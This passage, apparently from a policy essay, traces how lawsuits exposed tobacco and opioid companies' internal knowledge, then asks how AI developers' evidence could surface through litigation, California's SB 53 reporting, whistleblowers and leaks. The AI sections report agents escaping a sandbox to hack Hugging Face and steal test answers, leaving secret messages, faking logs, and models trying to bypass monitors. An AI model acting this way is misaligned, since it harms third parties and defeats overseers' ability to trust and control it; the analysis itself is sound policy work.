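Warnings are useful only if people act on them. The deaths at Bayway interrupted sales of leaded gasoline only briefly. Waymo's near misses had more effect, since the company lost its freeway service because of them before anyone was hurt. California's regulators already had the power to suspend Waymo's permit, and the company had to satisfy them before it could resume that service.

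## How court-ordered disclosure exposed tobacco and opioid companies

Measurements, population studies and death counts can show that a product is harmful, but not what its maker knew. Most of the evidence about what American cigarette and opioid companies knew came from lawsuits, and it came late. When the main tobacco files became public in 1998, scientists had agreed for more than thirty years that smoking causes lung cancer.

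### Discovery and privilege

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents, including private memos, and to give testimony. The main exception is privilege, which protects communications between lawyer and client so that people can speak frankly when they need legal advice. A related rule protects "work product", the material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit.

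Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) explain in *Decades of Deceit* that both protections are narrower than companies often claim. Privilege covers legal advice and requests for it, but not the underlying facts, so a laboratory report does not become privileged when a scientist sends a copy to the legal department. Under the crime-fraud exception, privilege also fails when a client uses a lawyer's help to carry out a crime or fraud, including one already under way. Privilege still protects advice about a defence for a past fraud.

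Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton represented Minnesota against the tobacco companies, so their history is one side's account, though they quote the documents and the court's findings at length.

### Forty years of failed lawsuits

Smokers began suing in 1954. The companies denied that smoking caused cancer, and juries accepted the denial. After a 1960 trial against R.J. Reynolds, the judge concluded that the jury had not believed that cigarettes caused the man's lung cancer. The company had in its files a 1953 survey of research in which its own scientist, Claude Teague, wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm the link. Ciresi and colleagues are sure that such documents would have changed the verdict. That is hard to know, because Teague was reviewing other people's research, but the jury might have trusted the company's doubts less if it had known that Teague did not share them.

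A second wave of suits came in the 1980s. Cigarette packets now carried warnings, so the companies argued that everybody knew the risks and that smokers had chosen freely. They still denied that anyone had proved the risks.

Tobacco companies made lawsuits ruinously expensive for the smokers who sued them. Company lawyers resisted every request for documents until a judge ordered them to comply. They obtained confidentiality orders, which stopped one smoker's lawyer from sharing documents with the next smoker's lawyer, and they questioned dozens of minor witnesses around the country in the last days before a trial. In 1988 a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote that the company had won by making the other side spend all its money.

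The family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, got further than anyone else. Their suit forced tobacco companies to release the first important internal papers, and in 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000. An appeals court overturned the award. In a companion case in 1992, federal judge H. Lee Sarokin found evidence of fraud in the companies' use of legal privilege and wrote that the industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation". The appeals court overturned that ruling on procedural grounds and removed him from the case. A year later, after ten years of litigation, the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw because it could not afford to continue.

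In 1994, Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of the company's papers. Many lawyers thought these were damaging enough that nobody needed more, but the page counts in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) show how wrong those lawyers were.

| Period | Internal pages disclosed | Source |
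|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1970s | Almost none | Smokers' lawsuits |
| 1980s | About 1.7 million | The Cipollone case and other smokers' lawsuits |
| 1994 | About 4,000 | Williams's leak |
| 1994–1998 | About 35 million | Minnesota's lawsuit |

### Minnesota's 35 million pages

Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued in August 1994 to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the companies could hardly defend themselves by arguing that the plaintiff had freely chosen to smoke. They also could not easily outspend a state government.

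The tobacco companies first offered only the documents they had already produced in other cases, and Minnesota refused. Brown & Williamson, which had previously handed over 1,350 pages, eventually produced more than four million. The companies' lawyers objected that they did not understand terms such as "smoking and health" and "addictive".

The most valuable early victory was gaining access to the indexes that company lawyers had made of the companies' files. Reynolds had spent $90 million on its indexing. The companies said the indexes were protected as lawyers' work product, but Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered them to hand over the plain facts in each entry, such as the date, author and title, and let them remove anything that revealed a lawyer's opinion. The dispute lasted sixteen months and went to the US Supreme Court. Fitzpatrick had calculated that without the indexes, five lawyers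 reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day would need nine years to read nine million pages, and the companies eventually produced almost four times that many.

Sources disagree about the size of the Minnesota tobacco document collection. Ciresi and colleagues report about 35 million pages, while CDC's *About the Minnesota Select Set* gives 27 million. The higher figure covers two depositories, one in Minneapolis for the American companies and one in Guildford, England, for British American Tobacco (BAT), which owned Brown & Williamson. The lower figure probably covers only Minneapolis, since the difference is about the size of the Guildford collection, so 35 million is the better total.

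### How the crime-fraud exception opened 39,000 documents

The companies withheld more than 230,000 other documents as privileged. Reynolds claimed privilege for over 19,000 documents about scientific research and described thousands of its withheld documents only by phrases such as "smoking and health issues". Minnesota argued that the companies were routing science through their lawyers to hide it, as part of a continuing fraud on smokers.

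In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that Minnesota had made a prima facie case of fraud, meaning it had enough evidence to support the accusation unless the companies rebutted it. The companies wanted a separate ruling on every document. Fitzpatrick estimated that one lawyer would need more than six years to read them all at five minutes each, so he had them sorted by subject. Mark Gehan, a lawyer he had appointed special master to examine the claims, then read random samples from each category.

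When the companies learned which documents Gehan had drawn for his sample, they dropped their privilege claims on many of them. Minnesota's lawyers said the companies were trying to skew the sample. Gehan kept the documents in the sample and said the withdrawals made him suspect the companies had claimed privilege too broadly.

Gehan asked whether fraud was more likely than not, which is a stricter test than most courts use at this stage. The companies could call witnesses and argue in private, without Minnesota's lawyers, but they called no witnesses during the four days of hearings on the main group of documents. In February 1998, during the trial, Gehan recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, which made up four of the fourteen categories. Some had never been privileged, because they contained science rather than legal advice, and others lost their protection under the crime-fraud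 exception. The companies appealed up to the Supreme Court, which refused on April 6 to delay the release.

That order left out about 83% of the documents on the privilege lists, but no earlier plaintiff had defeated more than a handful of the industry's privilege claims.

The companies settled on May 8, 1998, just before the case went to the jury. They agreed to pay Minnesota about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million. The settlement also gave the public access to both depositories for ten years, according to *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco*. In November the largest companies reached a national settlement with 46 states. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* reports that it required them to put their documents online and keep adding to them until 2010. Later lawsuits brought the public total to more than 47 million pages, according to *Tobacco industry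 issues management organizations*.

### What the tobacco documents proved

Company scientists and executives had privately accepted much of what the industry denied in public. In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from BAT, visited the American companies to find out how many people there believed that smoking caused lung cancer. Everyone they met did, except one person, who had no formal tie to a cigarette company. They reported that only the statistician Joseph Berkson, who suspected a hidden bias in the cohort studies, still seemed ready to doubt the statistics, and that nobody thought his reasoning sound. The industry funded Berkson anyway. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at Reynolds, called the evidence against cigarette smoke "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

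The companies were even further ahead of the public in what they knew about addiction. Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. The next year, the Surgeon General's committee described smoking as a habit rather than an addiction. No Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive until 1988, and the industry's Tobacco Institute replied that this contradicted common sense. In 1980, a Tobacco Institute employee had passed on a warning from the industry's lawyers that the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

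Lawyers decided much of what the tobacco industry's scientists studied. The companies had promised that the Council for Tobacco Research would investigate smoking impartially, but it ran "special projects" that lawyers picked for their usefulness in court and in public relations. According to one document, projects that the council's scientific director liked became council projects, and the rest became "lawyers' special projects", whose results the companies could call privileged. In 1978 the head of the cigarette maker Lorillard complained that the industry had "abdicated" the direction of its research to lawyers.

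The companies also agreed to avoid some research. In 1967 Reynolds opened a laboratory, nicknamed the "mouse house", where animals inhaled smoke. Early results showed emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue. The president of Philip Morris complained to his counterpart at Reynolds, and in 1970 Reynolds closed the laboratory and dismissed 26 scientists. Reynolds said it had business reasons, but a BAT memo from the time mentions a tacit agreement among the heads of the American companies not to do such work in-house. Gehan found that the companies had not rebutted the evidence for such an agreement.

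A 1972 Tobacco Institute memo is the clearest document about the industry's strategy. It describes nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and calls the strategy brilliantly conceived. Before the memo became public, an outsider could have taken the industry's scepticism for stubbornness or wishful thinking.

Minnesota's lawyers chose these examples from millions of pages, and the companies accused them of cherry-picking. Gehan noted that the companies had not disputed the documents' contents or produced other documents to show the selection was unrepresentative.

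### The 2006 racketeering judgment

A federal judge later examined the same kind of evidence at a full trial. The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed at organised crime. In August 2006, after nine months of hearings without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. Her findings covered the diseases that smoking causes, the addictiveness of nicotine, the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and marketing to young people. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009. Her findings carry more weight than a set of documents selected by the companies' opponents, because the companies could contest every document at trial.

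The penalties were modest by comparison. The government had wanted the companies to give up $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the law did not allow it. Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", extended the companies' duty to publish their documents, and ordered them to run advertisements correcting their false statements. The companies fought over the wording for years, and the first corrections appeared in November 2017. Some company documents are still closed. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, a study of how the companies lobbied a scientific committee, lists drafts of presentations that the companies continued to withhold.

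### Purdue's two guilty pleas

In May 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin. It admitted that some employees had told doctors that the drug was less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers, and it agreed to pay about $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. The plea exposed the false claim but little of the federal prosecutors' evidence. In a confidential 2006 memo, the prosecutors had concluded that Purdue knew of significant abuse soon after the drug's launch and concealed it. The *New York Times* revealed the memo in 2018.

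Purdue continued to break the law. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* (2026), between 2007 and 2017 the company marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of prescribing without a medical purpose. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to three felonies, admitting that it had paid doctors through a speakers' program to prescribe its opioids and had falsely told the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective program to keep its drugs off the black market.

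Settlements kept evidence from the public. Kentucky sued Purdue in 2007 and in August 2015 questioned Richard Sackler, a former president of the company and a member of the family that owned it. Four months later the state settled for $24 million, and the testimony stayed under seal. The medical news site STAT went to court to unseal the file, and Purdue fought it for three years. STAT and ProPublica published Sackler's testimony in 2019. It included emails from 1997 about doctors who wrongly thought that oxycodone, the drug in OxyContin, was weaker than morphine. Sackler and another executive had agreed not to correct the doctors.

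Those emails were 22 years old by then. Nobody can say how many doctors would have prescribed less if they had read the emails in 2007, but opioid prescribing rose for another five years after Kentucky sued.

Thousands of cities, counties and tribes later brought similar claims, and from December 2017 those in federal court went to a single judge in Ohio, Dan Polster. He at first kept federal records of pill shipments confidential. Newspapers appealed and won, and the records released in July 2019 showed that companies had distributed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 through 2012.

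In March 2021, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which already kept the tobacco papers, opened a public archive of opioid documents with Johns Hopkins University (UCSF, 2021). Gupta and colleagues used the archive to trace how companies had cited the 1980 letter on addiction.

### The Purdue settlement in 2026

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and settling the claims against it took almost seven years. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected an earlier version of the settlement because it would have shielded the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. That version would also have made documents public, according to UCSF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the ruling delayed disclosure as well as payment.

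The final settlement took effect on May 1, 2026. Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*, reports that members of the Sackler family will pay up to $7 billion over fifteen years and that victims can expect roughly $8,000 to $16,000 each. Some victims may get nothing because they cannot find prescription records from decades ago. Knoa Pharma, which has taken over Purdue's business, has a board appointed by the states and aims to combat the opioid crisis.

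On April 28 a federal judge sentenced Purdue for the crimes it admitted in 2020. She fined the company $3.544 billion and ordered it to forfeit $2 billion, according to Mealey's *Purdue Pharma Sentenced In Criminal Case Stemming From Role In Opioid Crisis* (2026). The government will collect only $225 million because it agreed to leave the rest of Purdue's money for the other claimants. Prosecutors charged the company but none of its owners or employees in the 2020 case.

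Purdue and the Sacklers must also release more than 30 million documents to the UCSF archive, according to *Minnesota to receive $59M more in opioid settlement dollars* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named* (Cole Schotz) puts the collection at about 100 million pages, nearly three times Minnesota's tobacco production. Purdue Pharma (2025) confirmed that the collection would include privileged documents. Purdue agreed to release these as part of a settlement, whereas Minnesota had to litigate up to the Supreme Court to get the cigarette companies' privileged documents.

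Other cases continue. In October 2026 the pharmacy chain CVS agreed to pay $315 million to settle a federal suit over opioid prescriptions (PBS News, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026). Opioid settlements now total more than $50 billion.

### What disclosure changed

The tobacco documents had almost no effect on scientific opinion about lung cancer. The Surgeon General's committee had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes the disease, and by 1990 more than nine in ten Americans told Gallup they agreed. Rodgman's secret reports from the 1950s mostly summarised published studies, and Ciresi and colleagues concede that they look fairly innocuous today. Addiction is the most likely exception, because officials might have called nicotine addictive much earlier than 1988 if the companies' research on it had come out in the 1960s.

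The opioid disclosures also came after medical guidance and trial results. In 2016 the CDC advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain, and the SPACE trial was published in 2018. The Sackler testimony became public in 2019, and the archive opened in 2021.

Disclosure did much more damage to the companies' credibility in court. In 1996 a Florida jury that had seen some of the leaked Brown & Williamson papers awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a smoker with lung cancer. When the company paid in 2001, he became the first individual smoker to collect a jury award from the industry. Other states suing the companies used documents that Minnesota's lawyers had selected. Three of those states settled before the 39,000 privileged documents came out, so those papers, which were the last and hardest to obtain, cannot fully explain why the industry gave in.

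The settlements then raised the price of cigarettes. The companies owed the 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and within days of signing they added 45 cents to the wholesale price of a pack, about a fifth of the retail price at the time. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% increase in price reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%, so this increase alone would have reduced it by about 8%. A tax could have had the same effect without the disclosure of any company documents.

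The documents also mattered to regulators. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes by arguing that manufacturers intended nicotine to act as a drug, and it needed evidence of that intent. In 1969 a Philip Morris scientist had agreed that cigarette smoke was a drug but warned of "dangerous F.D.A. implications" if the idea spread outside the company. The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim in 2000, and Congress gave the agency that authority in 2009.

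### Smoking in Britain

Smoking fell a long way in Britain without this kind of disclosure. No British smoker forced a cigarette company to open its files on anything like Minnesota's scale. A group of lung cancer patients sued two manufacturers in the 1990s but dropped the case in 1999, after a judge ruled against them on time limits.

| Adults who smoked cigarettes | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
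| 1974 | 45% | 37% |
| 1994 | 27% | 26% |
| 1998 | 28% | 24% |
| 2007 | 21% | 20% |

According to each government's household survey, the smoking rate fell by 18 percentage points in Britain and 11 in the United States between 1974 and 1994, before Minnesota had obtained any tobacco company documents. The Royal College of Physicians had published its own warning about smoking in 1962, cigarette advertising on British television ended in 1965, and later governments raised tobacco taxes repeatedly. The surveys also show that Britain still had the larger fall from 1998 to 2007, when the American files were open.

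The later period is a weaker comparison because British journalists and officials could also read the American documents, and BAT's papers were in Guildford. Britain also started with more smokers who could quit. The figures show that a large decline did not require disclosure, but they don't rule out an effect in the United States.

### Bendectin and breast implants

Lawsuits can also turn people against a product that evidence suggests is safe. Bendectin was a pill for morning sickness that millions of pregnant women took from the 1950s. Parents of children with birth defects sued its maker, Merrell, in about two thousand cases, and a few juries awarded large sums. Merrell had pleaded no contest in 1964 to charges over false data about a cholesterol drug, but more than thirty published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had not found that Bendectin caused malformations. Merrell won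 most of the cases but withdrew the pill in 1983 because of the cost of defending it. Afterwards, birth defects did not become rarer, and more women went into hospital with severe vomiting.

The plaintiffs' experts relied on animal tests, chemical comparisons and unpublished reanalyses of other people's data. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled in one of these cases, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, that federal judges must check whether an expert's methods are scientifically sound before a jury hears the testimony. The FDA approved the same combination of drugs again in 2013.

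The silicone breast implant case is closer to tobacco because the damaging memos were real. In them, employees of the manufacturer, Dow Corning, worried that the implants leaked silicone and that the company had tested them too little. In 1991 a jury awarded $7.3 million to a woman who blamed her implants for her connective tissue disease. The FDA restricted the implants in 1992, and Dow Corning went bankrupt in 1995 because of similar claims.

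The memos were good evidence that Dow Corning had been careless, but not that silicone caused connective-tissue disease. A Mayo Clinic study in 1994 compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 who did not. Five women with implants and ten without developed the disease, which is the same rate. With so few cases, the study could not rule out a moderate increase in risk, but larger studies agreed with its result. A panel of scientists appointed by a federal judge found no reliable link in 1998, and the Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion in 1999. The implants do rupture and cause local complications, and regulators later linked some types to a rare lymphoma. Dow Corning still paid about $3.2 billion under a settlement it had negotiated before the panel reported.

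Population studies corrected both mistakes, with help from judges willing to consult scientists or exclude weak testimony. More discovery would not have corrected them, because a jury that reads an alarming memo learns what an employee feared, and the employee may have been wrong.

### Exposing knowledge and exposing error

Discovery can reveal a gap between what a company believed and what it said only if someone wrote the belief down and nobody destroyed the record. A handwritten note in the files of Thomas Osdene, a research director at Philip Morris, contains instructions to ship documents to Cologne, where the company had a laboratory, and a statement that he would act on important letters and destroy them. When Minnesota's lawyers asked him about the note, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

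Companies can also learn to write less down. Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers* quotes a 1984 Reynolds newsletter that advised staff on "good paper" and warned them that a subpoena could reach memos in their desks or at home. An agreement not to do research is even more effective, because a company cannot be caught hiding results it never obtained. The cigarette makers' agreement still left some evidence. The BAT memo described it, and Philip Morris's former head of research, Helmut Wakeham, confirmed it when Minnesota's lawyers questioned him.

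People who sincerely believe a false claim don't write memos admitting that it is false. If someone had sued the Ethyl Corporation in the 1930s and obtained all the papers of its owners and suppliers, they would have found DuPont's confidential report on the poor precautions at Bayway and Frank Howard's private letter admitting that a rival benzene fuel was well established, both embarrassing to the companies. But Robert Kehoe seems to have believed that lead in the blood was natural, and he said the same in his laboratory as he did to the Senate. His files might have held useful raw data, such as his measurements of lead in the Mexican villagers' dishes, but a lawyer looking for admissions would probably have passed over them. Someone would first have had to suspect that Kehoe was wrong, and nobody had the measurements to prove it until Clair Patterson built a cleaner laboratory.

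## How AI companies' internal evidence could come to light

If a developer announced that it had solved alignment while some of its staff doubted the claim, those doubts could become public through lawsuits, mandatory reports, whistleblowers, leaks or the company's own publications. A break-in in the summer of 2026 showed how several of these routes work.

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own. OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose this, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena,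 2026). The public first heard of the break-in from the victim, but a false claim about alignment might have no victim until much later.

### Lawsuits over deaths and shootings

By June 2026 OpenAI faced more than 20 individual lawsuits, and a California court had just combined 12 product liability cases into one proceeding, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Many of the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to a suicide or to delusions. Others are relatives of people killed in shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Character.AI settled five lawsuits in January, so no jury will see its files in those cases.

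Plaintiffs usually get a company's documents only if their case survives an early motion to dismiss. *Up in Smoke* (Wietlispach, 2025) describes how internet companies won such motions for decades under Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That defence suits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the text. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one. Other courts had already rejected similar arguments.

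On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it harmed users, and seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Like Minnesota in its tobacco case, Florida can afford a long lawsuit and does not have to defend one user's choices.

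These cases can uncover what OpenAI knew about vulnerable users and how it tested ChatGPT. They are less likely to uncover a memo expressing doubt that a new training method will work on future systems, because a judge would question the memo's relevance to a death involving an older model. Florida's case might have a better chance of uncovering such a memo, since the state's motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

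Lawsuits that aren't about safety can also bring out internal records, as Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI did. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. In sworn testimony in October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of "a consistent pattern of lying". The memo was mostly about Altman's honesty rather than any model's behaviour, but the public would have to take his word on safety. It came to light because Musk had a grievance that a court would hear and the money to pursue it.

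More plaintiffs may follow. Bloomberg Law notes that the national opioid litigation grew from 64 consolidated cases in 2017 to more than 3,000. But a false claim about alignment could cause harm before anyone had grounds to sue.

### A false claim that has injured nobody

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff must have "standing", which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. State courts are sometimes more flexible about standing, but a product liability claim requires an injury there too.

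The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The court let those whose reports had gone to other businesses sue over the false alerts, but not the 6,332 whose files had stayed inside the company. A model with a flaw that has not yet shown itself is much like those unsent files, so someone who merely lives in a world with such a model would probably have no standing to sue.

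Customers might have a better case if they had paid extra for a system advertised as safe to leave unsupervised, because overpaying is an injury even if nothing goes wrong. A rival that lost sales could sue over false advertising. Both would have to show that the claim was false, which is hard to do before seeing the company's files.

Investors who lost money when the truth came out could sue for securities fraud. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, describe such a case against General Motors and its driverless car company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full account came out only after California suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025 a federal court let investors' main claims proceed, partly because the regulatory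 record did not match Cruise's public statements.

The court would not let investors sue over Cruise's description of its cars as "fully driverless", which they would have taken to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. But the court could compare Cruise's claim of "Level 4" autonomy with the cars, because an engineering standard defines that term.

No standard defines "aligned" or "solved", so a court might treat "we have solved alignment" as sales talk. A more specific claim, such as "our model deceived users in fewer than one in a million sessions", could be proved false. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, say that plain, non-technical wording is safer in public statements, but a developer that took this advice would make its boldest claims in the words that are hardest to test.

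Investors suing under securities law generally cannot demand documents until a judge decides that their complaint contains facts strongly suggesting that the company knew it was misleading them. Without a leak, a whistleblower or a public report, they may have no such facts.

The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over detailed information without accusing them of anything, and in September 2025 it used this power on makers of companion chatbots. A state attorney general can sue over deceptive marketing without finding an injured customer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. These powers are probably the best legal route to the files behind an untested alignment claim, but an official has to choose to use them.

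### The tobacco argument for disclosure

Bommasani and colleagues argued in the 2025 California report against waiting for a lawsuit to bring out companies' evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report in September 2024, around the time he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill. The report's tobacco example shows what happens when an industry knows more about a product's risks than anyone else and nobody makes it share what it knows. Lawsuits eventually brought out the cigarette companies' evidence, but only after decades of illness and at great cost to the companies.

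Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should require disclosure while the rules are still open to change. They thought disclosure alone would not be enough, because cigarette makers had distorted evidence that was already public, so they also wanted outsiders to verify companies' claims. They added that published and verified evidence could help developers with good safety practices in court. They did not suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

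The tobacco history supports this argument less strongly than the report implies, because scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer without the companies' files. The argument is stronger for AI because outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, whereas anyone could buy cigarettes and governments counted the deaths.

### What developers must report

California acted on the report in September 2025 by passing SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the law covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and puts stricter duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as a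 risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models at a lower threshold, normally 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details of those rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
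| Risk reports to government | Summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Under the code, a report on each model's risks, around the time of release |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days |
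| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Pao and colleagues report that Connecticut's S.B. 5 requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of all anonymous internal reports of catastrophic risk. Directors who received such a summary could hardly say that nobody had told them. If the company had meanwhile told investors that its models were safe, the summary would be good evidence that it knew better. SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel for staff and to brief directors every quarter.

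SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, a rule that bears directly on false alignment claims. The attorney general can enforce it without an injured plaintiff, which makes up for some of the limits of private lawsuits. However, the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue.

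The public will see little of what companies report to California, because the state exempts these reports from its public records law. The state's emergency office must publish an annual summary of incidents, but it must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security (statute text on Counsel Stack).

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

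At a hearing on August 10, a state official said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. California, New York and Illinois all define the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of these require actual harm, which must be at least bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

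When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much more like deception, though it does not establish whether the break-in met the rest of the definition. The facts needed to decide whether OpenAI had to report became available only after the official had given his answer, through an investigation that OpenAI had chosen to allow.

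Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, and to let officials demand details. Companies now have to supply little more than a date and a short summary. The EU's code is broader in one respect, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is injured, but it is less clear how it applies to unreleased models. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed as a bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

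Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers must send a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to send. A minimum standard for the assessments would remove the incentive to assess less.

California also does not routinely check what it receives. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that enforcement depends on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders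 can notice when a public document is missing, but they cannot detect a misleading summary that only the state has read.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 California report, defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws, but it too says the state should receive enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the California report and has since joined Anthropic.

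### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal something that no report covers, such as a meeting in which managers dismissed a bad test result. The employee has to understand what the result means, be willing to risk their career, and have someone safe to tell.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who came across a suppressed evaluation would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that break no law. SB 53 protects reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists.

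The EU's whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also cover contractors, former staff and job applicants, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. In *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative had praised the California report for stressing whistleblowing but thought its advice fell short of the best international practice.

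Employees can also have financial reasons to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. Employees who still own shares would lose money if they discredited a claim that had raised the company's value.

In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and in September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over safety. Such letters and resignations show that insiders are worried, but they provide little evidence that outsiders can check, and a company can find other employees who disagree.

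### Leaks and voluntary publication

In September 2026, unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models behaved in ways evaluators would consider problematic. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that models had escaped from test environments and tried to bypass monitors, and that most of the incidents had caused no known harm in the real world. Two days later, before either company had published a full count, Florida cited the article in its request for an injunction.

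The leaked total is hard to interpret because it came without a rate or a description of the tests. Some of the incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave, and sources told Mills that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic had published a more useful figure that week, reporting that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an adversarial test that it could not solve any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

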